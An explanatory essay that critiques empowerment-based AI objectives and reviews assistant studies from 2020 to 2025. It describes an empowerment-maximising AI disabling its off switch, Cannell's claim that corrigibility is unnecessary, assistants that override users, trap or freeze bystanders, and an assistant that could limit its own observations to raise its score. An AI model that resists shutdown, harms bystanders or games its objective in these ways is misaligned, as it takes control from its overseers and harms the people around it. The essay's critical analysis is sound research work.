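Designers would need a way to give an AI the objective of empowering humans. Byrnes doubted that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment from ordinary examples, since he has the concept himself yet has no idea how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He also worried about training an AI to care, because a person upset by somebody's helplessness can relieve the discomfort by helping them, avoiding thinking about them, or no longer regarding them as a person who matters.

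Cannell replied that the designers would build the empowerment calculation into the AI rather than rely on a concept it had learned. They would have to connect the calculation to the AI's model of the world, but he said the designers of a selfish AI would face the same problem. The problem seems harder for human empowerment, though, because an AI has direct access to its own actions and sensor readings but has to infer where a person is, what they can do and what they notice.

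Checking whether the designers had succeeded would also be hard. Both kinds of AI would start by gathering knowledge and resources, so Cannell expects that people couldn't tell them apart by what they say or do. He suggests testing them in simulated worlds, where the difference might emerge sooner, and inspecting their internal workings.

If the tests missed something, people would want the AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it, pause it or switch it off. Cannell considers corrigibility unnecessary for an AI that has the right objective from the start. He also argues that an AI that aims to empower people will give them power over itself.

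A small invented example suggests this is only partly true. Suppose you can bring about eight outcomes with the AI's help and four without it. If your off switch works, "AI off" is a ninth outcome, so you have log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, until you use it and 2 bits afterwards. If the AI disables the switch, you have 3 bits permanently. An AI that expects you to press the switch half the time would score 2.58 bits on average by leaving it alone, which is less than 3, so it disables the switch. This is still an improvement on an AI that maximises its own empowerment, which would disable the switch even at a 1% chance of your pressing it, but the AI leaves the switch alone only if it thinks that chance is below about 15%.

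### Innate drives

Cannell also argues that evolution built brains that mostly pursue empowerment, because reproduction is too far ahead for a brain to plan for. It comes roughly 32 years after birth, which he puts at about 100 billion cycles of brain activity. He argues that curiosity, status and even fun derive from empowerment. If so, an AI that empowers us would give us most of what we already want.

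In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes replies that many of these drives are innate. An infant cannot calculate which actions will give it more options. Adults often can't either. A quick-tempered person may gain a protective reputation, but they get angry because of their personality and may never notice the benefit. Fear of heights preserves people's options by keeping them from falling, but what they fear is the height itself. Byrnes accepts that people learn to want some things, such as money, because those things are useful. Sex and caring for children and relatives don't fit the theory at all, because they serve reproduction even when they reduce a person's options.

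Byrnes and Cannell disagree most clearly about status. Cannell says that infants have a general drive to control whatever affects them, first their own limbs and later their parents' beliefs, and that the desire for status grows out of this drive. Byrnes strongly believes that people have a separate innate drive for status.

Critics can object to the proposal even if evolution gave us a sense of fun because playful animals gained more control, since people now want to have fun whether or not it gives them control. Byrnes points out that approximations become inaccurate in new environments, such as a world with very capable AI. Cannell thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to fade anyway. Byrnes replies that these values determine whether the future is worth having, so we should care a great deal about how they change.

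### Paternalism and locked-in values

Another argument for human empowerment doesn't depend on convergence. An AI that acts on its own view of what is good for people is paternalistic, even if its view is usually right. An AI that learns today's values and acts on them for centuries could make those values permanent, along with any mistakes it made in learning them. Cannell warns that locking in the wrong values could be disastrous. An AI that only increases people's options would seem to avoid both problems, because it leaves people free to decide what to do and to change their minds later.

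This is an advantage over an AI with a fixed list of human values. If a robot that maximises your empowerment gives you an option you don't want, you have lost little. But preferring more options is also a value judgement, and the designer has to specify it in some detail. Salge and Polani point out that the choice of which human sensors to model determines which abilities the robot protects. A robot that models only a person's position will clear a path for them, but nothing in its objective protects their ability to talk to their friends. The formula also gives equal weight to every difference it can detect, so a choice among eight breakfast cereals counts for more (3 bits) than the choice of whether to have a child (1 bit).

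An AI that maximises human empowerment can also be paternalistic. Somebody who enters a monastery, signs a binding contract or gives away a fortune has chosen to have fewer options, and an AI that tries to stop them is imposing a view about how to live. Such an AI would also lock in a preference for keeping options open, which many people don't share.

JenniferRM suggested that the AI should offer to empower people and do nothing to them without their permission. A person could then accept wealth and refuse changes to their mind. This would deal with many of the objections, but only by adding a rule that isn't in the empowerment formula. An AI that still maximised the empowerment score would also have an incentive to word its offers so that people accepted them.

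## Assistants trained to empower people, 2020 to 2025

Many of these objections concern very capable AI, and human empowerment might still be a good objective for a modest assistant that helps somebody with one task. Most research on assistance starts by inferring the person's goal from their behaviour. If the inference is wrong, the assistant works towards something the person doesn't want, so an assistant that doesn't need to know the goal would be useful. Researchers, many of them at UC Berkeley, began to build such assistants in 2020. Computing channel capacity for a real person was impractical, so they replaced it with quantities easier to estimate, and their results depend a good deal on which quantity they used.

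### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), trained assistants on the reward

R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers anything unrelated to helping with the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is a weight.

The first experiment used a grid in which a simulated person walked towards a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could push the blocks but didn't know the goal. To estimate empowerment, the program simulated 1,000 random sequences of actions, counted the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count.

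The rival assistant used goal inference, updating a probability for each candidate goal after every move the person made. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Blocks trap person in a corner | Blocks trap person at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
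| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster than maximising empowerment, and equally reliable, when the list of goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither did anything useful again. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

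For tests with real people they needed a faster estimate, so they simulated a few random sequences and used the variance of the final positions. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose one person can reach only two points, 5 metres to the left or right, and another can reach any of the 11 whole-metre marks from one point to the other. If each chooses at random, the first person's variance is 25 and the second's is 10, although the first has only 1 bit of empowerment and the second about 3.46. The shortcut also assumes that noise is the same everywhere, because otherwise a gusty spot would look like a place with many options. In the grid, the shortcut was nearly as reliable as the direct count but took more steps.

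The test with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot received data on the craft and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags. It replaced an input only if it rated that input much worse than the best one available. Twenty people played 50 games with a copilot trained with the empowerment term and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other.

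This is a large improvement, but it isn't quite assistance without a goal, because both copilots earned reward in training for landing at the right site, and the empowerment term had a weight of only 0.001. Participants rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7) and for how much control they had (4.7 against 3.6), though the second difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft and took away some of their control over the side thrusters. When the researchers set the weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which is the failure that Cannell's critics cited.

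### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which the program can try out the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They gave it the goal of increasing another agent's choice, which they measured in three ways:

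- discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach in n steps
- entropic choice is the entropy of its state after n steps, given how it usually behaves
- immediate choice is the entropy of its next action

In a world without noise, entropic choice equals the agent's effective empowerment. With noise, it also counts variation that the agent doesn't control, as in the room with the machine that throws people about.

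One test was a grid in which the other agent, called the leader, could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple was at the end of a corridor, and the helper only had to stay out of the way. With a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper did both. With the same weight but a short horizon, it stood in the corridor's entrance and kept the leader from the apple, because a dead end offers few choices.

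Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps and left the corridor clear only at 1, so no horizon worked in both tests. They suspect AvE's estimate mixed up the empowerment of the two agents.

In larger worlds, the researchers used only immediate choice, which they calculated directly from the leader's policy. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers think this is because changes in the leader's immediate choice give feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes only when the leader is caught or leaves the arena.

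These are good results for a helper that has no information about rewards, but immediate choice measures how undecided the leader is, which is a strange thing to maximise. Suppose the leader has two equally good routes and takes each half the time, so immediate choice is 1 bit. If the helper improves one route so much that the leader takes it nine times in ten, immediate choice falls to 0.47 bits, and the helper loses reward even though it has helped the leader.

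### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random simulations become uninformative in complicated worlds, because random behaviour rarely gets anywhere interesting. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimated effective empowerment from what the person actually does. Their objective is the average of

Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is a later state. The program draws s⁺ at a random distance into the future, about ten steps on average if γ is 0.9. The sum gives the assistant a reason to help the person reach situations where their actions will matter, as well as to increase their influence now.

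Training repeats five steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records the states and actions.
2. One neural network turns the current state and both parties' actions into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the state and the assistant's action, leaving out the person's. A third converts later states.
3. Contrastive training, which EELMA later used on records of language model agents, teaches the networks to match the lists for each moment with the later state that really followed.
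4. For each later state, the program subtracts the match score without the person's action from the score with it. Apart from a constant, the difference approximates log [p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺ | s)].
5. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy.

Suppose a person steps towards a doorway, which gives them a 60% chance of being in the next room later. If their average chance across all the actions they could have taken was 15%, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(60/15), or 2 bits, when they get there. If blocks surround the person, no action changes where they end up, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The assistant can earn more by moving a block.

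Myers and colleagues made the block-pushing task harder by adding blocks. With two blocks, their assistant learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did as well. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained to imitate human players in place of the person. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is an assistant that tries to work out what the other cook wants.

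| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method did best in every comparison, but random behaviour also did surprisingly well, so the table is weaker evidence against reward inference in general than it seems. In one episode, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead increased the effect of the cook's action, but presumably delayed the meal.

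The method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might do so to raise its score. They tested the method only with simulated people.

### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers and colleagues also give a theorem that connects their objective to what the person wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the objective above, measured with natural logarithms, and e is about 2.718. J is the reward the person earns, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. The theorem makes four assumptions:

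- The person takes better actions with exponentially higher probability, so with β at 10, an action worth 0.1 more is about 2.7 times as likely.
- The person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the world, with none favoured in advance.
- Given unlimited time, the person can reach every state.
- The discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

If β is 10 and E is 1, the person's average reward must be at least 0.27. If the assistant raises E to 4, the guaranteed minimum rises to 0.54. The actual reward may already have been above 0.54, so raising the minimum doesn't necessarily make the person better off. The guarantee is also weaker for people who choose more carefully, since doubling β halves the minimum for the same E.

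The assumptions leave out much of what matters in practice. If the person can always get everywhere, there are no fatal accidents or irreversible choices. An average over all possible goals is also a poor guide to one person with one goal. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a family that has a child and so has fewer choices of holiday. They don't want an assistant to hinder the choice to have a child.

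Under the last assumption, as γ approaches 1, the later state moves so far into the future that the person's present action no longer affects it, as the proof notes. The action is still informative about that state, but only because it reveals the person's goal, which determines where they will spend their time. The man with the umbrella was a similar case, since his behaviour predicted wet streets without causing them. In the limit that the theorem covers, the objective therefore measures how clearly people's actions reveal their goals rather than how much control they have.

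### Stopping where the person has a decision to make

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to language models. In its example, a coding assistant suggests a large block of code, and the user accepts it and then spends time fixing the one wrong assumption in it. The goal was an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has something to decide.

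Their method, Empower, starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and asks how much of what came next an assistant should have written. A language model gives each successive token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the code so far. The method then picks the largest length i for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | code so far) < η

where η is a threshold. This total, the cumulative negative log-likelihood, grows with every token, slowly while the text is predictable and sharply when it isn't. The assistant trains on the text up to that length, followed by a signal to stop.

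Suppose a programmer typed `for i in`, then continued with `range(n):` and, on the next line, `total += price`. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next piece | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.04 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.06 |
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.21 |
| `):` | 0.94 | 0.812 | 0.30 |
| `total` | 0.30 | 0.244 | 2.04 |
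| `+=` | 0.80 | 0.195 | 2.36 |
| `price` | 0.25 | 0.049 | 4.36 |

With the threshold η at 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the first line and stop, which leaves the programmer to decide what the loop should do. With η at 4, it learns to write `total +=` as well, which makes the loop add something up. The whole completion must have a probability above about 80% when η is 0.32, but only above 6.25% when η is 4. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with people.

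The rule selects training examples, and the trained assistant then determines where each suggestion ends. Nobody has to rate the suggestions. The programs used for training were attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote these solutions, which stood in for human-written text.

### Simulated programmers

In the simulated study, a large language model played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to 10 tokens. The programmer could not revise earlier code.

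According to the abstract, Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The fine-tuned baseline learned to write the programmer's next 20 tokens, wherever that ended, and the untrained baseline was limited to 10 tokens per suggestion.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned baseline | Untrained, 10 tokens |
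|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |

For Llama-3.1-8B helping Gemma, the main pairing in the study, the improvement over this baseline is about 150%. The 192% figure is closest to the result for the same assistant with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, where success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. But the 9.7% came from a version of the assistant that fine-tuning had made worse. With no training or length limit, the assistant had helped the programmer solve 17.0% of problems, and 28.2% is about a 66% improvement over that. Qwen3-8B's advantage with the same programmer, 21.8% against 19.8%, is within the margin of error.

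Empower still had the highest success rate in every pairing, and it also scored best on a measure that penalises the text a programmer has to read and write. Ellis and colleagues do not report the success rate of the programmer working alone. Both simulated programmers were much larger models than their assistants, so an assistant could look good mainly by interfering less. Ellis and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that a programmer who rejects most suggestions may succeed without the assistant's help.

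### Eighteen people

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems, such as simulating a player crossing a grid with lava. They spent 25 minutes on the problem with no assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with Empower and the other not, with the second limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers chose these two after participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

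| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) preferred Empower. If people had no preference, at least that many would choose it by chance about 1.5% of the time. Participants accepted Empower's suggestions at a 31% higher rate, and it made 38% fewer of them. Eleven participants (61%) also found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance.

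Participants evidently liked Empower, but it is less clear that they liked it because its suggestions stopped in the right places. Its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's and much less frequent, and participants might also have liked an untrained assistant that made suggestions less often. They ignored or rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants. They accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's higher acceptance rate didn't mean more accepted help. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved the problem more often or faster. Participants had also worked on the problem before either assistant appeared, so they may have wanted help with typing more than with ideas.

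### From channel capacity to predictable text

The rule used to train Empower differs from channel capacity in several ways. Ellis and colleagues drop the maximisation, which leaves effective empowerment, and then count only the effect of the person's next token. Myers and colleagues had found in the grid world that an assistant considering only immediate empowerment did much worse than one that planned ahead.

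The next step replaces mutual information with something larger. What a token tells you about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

This supports one half of the rule. If the person's next token is almost certain, their choice carries almost no information, so little is lost if the assistant types it. The other half doesn't follow, because a choice can be hard to predict and still not matter. A programmer who is equally likely to name a variable `total`, `result`, `count` or `s` has 2 bits of uncertainty, but the program runs the same way whichever they pick.

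Finally, the method estimates the uncertainty from the single token that the programmer happened to write. If a comparison needs `<` nine times in ten and `<=` otherwise, the true uncertainty is 0.47 bits. When the programmer wrote `<`, the estimate is only 0.15 bits, which is under the threshold, so the assistant learns to fill it in. When the programmer wrote `<=`, the estimate is 3.32 bits and the rule stops there. The assistant therefore learns to write `<`, and a programmer who needs `<=` has to notice the mistake. Predictable text can still be important, since the wrong operator here can cause an off-by-one error.

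The assistant would not have been more useful, though, if it had maximised capacity itself. Someone at a keyboard with 100 keys has 6.64 bits of control over the next change to the file. Adding a suggestion that they can accept with one more key raises this to 6.66 bits, even if the suggestion is gibberish. The assistant's rule is more useful than capacity because it relies on what programmers usually write, which is partly a guess about what this programmer is trying to do. Predicting someone's next line from their code so far involves inferring a good deal about their intentions, although Ellis and colleagues say that their method doesn't infer intentions, and the language model is never given the problem statement.

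Empower is thus best understood as an autocomplete that stops when it is no longer confident. Empowerment motivated this design, and the experiments support it. But they provide much less evidence about empowerment as an objective, because the assistant never compares possible futures to see which would leave the person with more control.

### Asking, waiting and pleasing the user

An assistant that is unsure what somebody wants could also ask. Ellis and colleagues object that questions interrupt people, but Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained agents to account for this burden. The agents earned reward for completing the task, for asking questions that took the user little effort to answer, and for following the user's preferences. On two benchmarks, one for software engineering and one for web research, they beat strong models, including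 GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points. Training relied on simulated users, and a person who doesn't know what they want can't answer every question. But when a task has a definite goal, asking a good question seems more direct than preserving every option, though Ellis and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one that asks.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) supports their view that assistants do too much. It compared how people and language models help a student who is reasoning through a problem. Language models stepped in 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through, while people stepped in 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through. The models also revealed the full solution about twice as often. An assistant that learned when to hold back would correct this fault, whatever theory its designers used.

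A user's preference is weaker evidence that an assistant has empowered them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. People may like an assistant because it leaves decisions to them or because it makes decisions for them. The 14 participants who preferred Empower probably did so for the first reason, since it wrote so little, but a preference vote alone isn't enough to tell.

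In their abstract, Ellis and colleagues present the method as a framework for "useful aligned AI agents at scale". That claim goes well beyond what a study of 18 volunteers doing a short programming exercise can show. Neither these volunteers nor the 20 people who played Lunar Lander had any conflict with their assistant, and the assistants had no means of acquiring resources, changing anyone's values or resisting correction. The studies therefore couldn't have detected most of the problems that Cannell's critics raised. Lunar Lander was the only task in which reaching the goal used up a person's options, since a craft that has landed can't go anywhere else. In that task, the assistant helped only when it gave empowerment very little weight.

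## How maximising one person's empowerment goes wrong

The hovering Lunar Lander copilot at least kept the craft where it could still land. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can do worse by giving them a great deal of control over things they don't care about while leaving them unable to get anything they want. It can also take control away from other people nearby.

### A board of useless switches

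Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which the person being helped ends up worse off. The person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of the rooms, but the robot helping them doesn't know which. The hall also has a board of seven switches that aren't connected to anything. The robot can either unlock the doors, which jams the switches, or free the switches, which locks the doors. The person has three steps and can't leave a room after entering it.

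If the robot frees the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven at each step or leave the board alone. That gives eight choices per step, and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences over three steps. If the robot unlocks the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall, which gives only 13 sequences.

| The robot's choice | Possible sequences | Person's empowerment | Rooms the person can enter |
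|---|---|---|---|
| Free the switches | 512 | 9 bits | none |
| Unlock the doors | 13 | 3.70 bits | all four |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore free the switches and lock the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did their derivations under their direction, but anyone can check this result by counting.

Unlike the person in front of the encrypting box, this person understands what their actions do. They can produce any of the 512 sequences on purpose but have no reason to want any of them, so Cannell's proposal to count only what a person could work out how to do wouldn't help.

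### Why a longer horizon makes it worse

With m switches, N rooms and a horizon of T steps, the two scores are

switches: T × log₂(m + 1)

doors: log₂(NT + 1)

Each extra step lets the person flip another switch, which multiplies the number of sequences by eight and adds 3 bits. With the doors unlocked, an extra step adds only four sequences, because the person could enter each room one step later and nothing more happens once they are inside. At ten steps, the switches score 30 bits and the doors 5.36. At a hundred steps, they score 300 and 8.65. Even a single switch scores higher than the four rooms with a horizon of five steps, by 5 bits to 4.39. A longer horizon doesn't help here, although Cannell had blamed the hovering copilot on a short one.

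This growth depends on counting the whole sequence of events, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, whereas the 2005 definition counts only the final state. By that definition, after three steps the person could have left the board in any of 64 arrangements (6 bits) or could be in any of five places (2.32 bits). The robot would still free the switches, but the gap would stop growing at seven steps, when the person can reach all 128 arrangements of the board.

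The robot in the example also has to choose between unlocking the doors and freeing the switches. If it could do both at the same time, it would, because the person would then have 9.65 bits of empowerment. The assistant provides useless control instead of useful control only when it lacks the time, space or permission to provide both.

What the assistant does also depends on which kind of empowerment it maximises. Suppose the person always heads straight for the room they want, and is equally likely to want any of the four. Their effective empowerment is zero while the doors are locked, because nothing they try has any effect, and 2 bits once the doors are unlocked. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment, like the one Myers and colleagues trained, would therefore unlock the doors. But if the person gave up and started playing with the switches, the assistant would have a reason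 to keep the switches free. The grid-world method of Du and colleagues, which counts the outcomes of random actions, would favour the switches from the start.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that people's goals are usually few and coarse compared with the details of their surroundings. We care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is. Software has many equivalents of the switchboard. An app with 16 colour themes, eight fonts and four layouts gives its user 9 bits of control over its appearance. If the app had no way to cancel a subscription, a cancel button would add at most 1 bit, whereas a choice of four backgrounds would add 2. A program designing the app to maximise capacity, with room for one more feature, would add the backgrounds rather than the cancel button.

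The proof shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. Real assistants can often help with something useful and something useless at once. But the failure arises when the capacity to help is limited and there are many more controllable details than goals, and these conditions are common.

### Taking control from a bystander

An assistant can also harm somebody else while helping its user. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) reported this in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract on caregiving. They noted that earlier work assumed one assistant and one person, but a robot in a patient's home would also affect relatives and carers. They posted a full study in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, and a later version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a fourth researcher and a theorem.

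A bystander is a person who shares an assistant's environment but is not the one it serves. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms and the best times of day. This obstructs the manager's colleagues, though unintentionally, because the assistant's objective doesn't include them.

They define the harm by comparison with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

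disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode with later steps discounted. If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The comparison is meant to isolate the assistant's contribution. A bystander who starts in a cramped corner has little empowerment with either assistant, so the definition doesn't count this as disempowerment by the trained one.

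The program estimates a bystander's empowerment by trying each of their possible first moves, letting everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and calculating how much information the first move gives about where the bystander ends up. In the five-cell corridor, a bystander in the middle cell with a horizon of two steps has an estimated empowerment of 0.61 bits. If an assistant leaves an immovable box in the cell to the right, this falls to 0.21 bits, a loss of 0.40 bits at that step.

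Yang and colleagues argue that this measure detects harm that penalties such as relative reachability would miss. Suppose a bystander used to choose which floor a lift went to, and an assistant now chooses instead. The lift still visits every floor, so every floor is still reachable, but the bystander's button no longer has any effect.

### The theorem on trade-offs

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which an assistant disempowers a bystander. They define a trade-off action as one that, compared with the reference assistant, raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least some fixed amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the extra probability with which the trained assistant chooses such actions, added up over the states it visits. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. The theorem states that the assistant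 disempowers the bystander if

η × δ > ε

For example, suppose the trained assistant takes four more trade-off actions than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's control by 0.5 bits, for a total loss of 2 bits. If the assistant's other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up with less control.

This is little more than the observation that people are worse off when their losses exceed their gains. The size of the user's gain doesn't appear in the inequality, and explains only why an assistant trained to empower the user would choose such actions. The proof as sketched also seems flawed, because it adds up the losses from successive actions when each loss is already a long-run total. If an assistant needs ten moves to block a doorway, the sum can count the blocked doorway ten times. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which actions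 cause the harm than for calculating how much harm they do.

The clearest case is a bottleneck that the assistant controls, such as a narrow hallway. If moving a box into the hallway frees the user but traps a bystander, an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has a reason to move it there.

### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues tested for such actions in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square and earn 1 point for reaching it, after which the goal moves. Neither can walk through a box. The assistant can move boxes but doesn't know where either person wants to go, unless its objective involves the user's goal. Training it for 250 rounds takes about three minutes on one graphics card, so the researchers could test many layouts.

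Disempowerment occurred in 27–56% of the randomly generated environments when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49–96% when it used goal inference. The rate depended on what the assistant could do and what it was trained to maximise. It may be higher with goal inference because an assistant working towards a particular destination has even less reason to keep other routes open, but this is only a guess.

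These figures change the lesson of the study, and its new title reflects the change. In the first version, Yang and colleagues presented disempowerment as a flaw in objectives that don't refer to the user's goal. The later results suggest a problem with serving one person among several. In these tests, maximising empowerment did less damage than the obvious alternative.

The assistant's abilities also affected the rate, but more capable assistants weren't always more harmful. The first version compared four sets of abilities in layouts that the researchers had designed by hand:

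- An assistant that could push and pull boxes pushed one across the end of a hallway, which trapped the bystander, and never pulled it back. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box.
- An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.
- An assistant without a body, which could move any box on the grid, also trapped the bystander, although it couldn't get in anyone's way itself.
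- An assistant that could also freeze the bystander for four steps learned to do so more and more often during training.

The assistant's only objective was to increase the user's empowerment, and the more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had. This is probably the noise problem again, since a bystander who moves around can block the user or make the results of the user's actions less predictable. A machine that maximises one person's empowerment instead of its own can still treat everybody else's free choices as interference.

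The researchers also varied the positions of the goal and of a key that people needed to enter it. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. This rate is much higher than the 27–56% in generated environments because all 110 variations kept the same hallway, walls, boxes and starting positions.

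Even the generated environments weren't a neutral sample, because the program that created them placed the user where boxes could trap them, put boxes on the adjacent squares, and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore had a lot to gain by moving boxes for the user, and the bystander started with a clear path that those boxes could block. The percentages measure how often assistance caused harm in this kind of environment, not how often it would in a home or an office.

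### Maximising both people's empowerment

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. This worked fairly well, though Yang and colleagues had expected it not to solve the problem. They tested it in the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In 52% of them, the bystander's empowerment rose to an average of about 2% above its level with a random assistant. In the rest, it was 0.6% below that level, a difference that was not statistically significant.

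The user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the layout the researchers examined most closely, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

The claims for this remedy have become more cautious over time. In the 2025 conference abstract, Yang and colleagues wrote that extending empowerment to several people let an assistant help one person without harming another. The November version's abstract added that this reduced the user's reward. The current version omits these results from its abstract and reports them as a preliminary mitigation, with details in an appendix. In the first version, the lower reward led Yang and colleagues to question whether joint empowerment was an effective way to assist a user at all. They now suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user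 may be better aligned with society's values. They leave open whose interests an assistant should serve.

In the hallway example, the assistant trapped the bystander without any benefit to the user, so even a small weight on the bystander's empowerment might have prevented this. The reported results come from weighting both people's empowerment equally, so they don't show how much a smaller weight would protect the bystander.

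An assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment can still disempower the bystander. It will take 1 bit from the bystander whenever this gives the user more than 1 bit. Yang and colleagues also point out that the assistant must know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic when there are many of them. A robot in a hospital corridor would have to model every patient, visitor and nurse, including people who arrive after it acts.

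### How far the results extend

The people in these experiments are programs with fixed policies, which in the current version follow the shortest path to their goal. A real bystander who found a box blocking the doorway would ask somebody to move it, complain to the user or learn to leave earlier, and the user might well tell the assistant to stop. Yang and colleagues chose fixed policies to keep the first test simple, and acknowledge that real people may adapt. The results probably overstate the harm where people can talk to each other, but they may be more realistic for software that affects people who don't know it exists.

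The grids were also only five squares by five, and the horizon was three steps. One box takes up a twenty-fifth of such a grid, so it can easily block somebody. In a larger space, the bystander could often walk around it. But a three-step horizon misses losses that take longer to appear.

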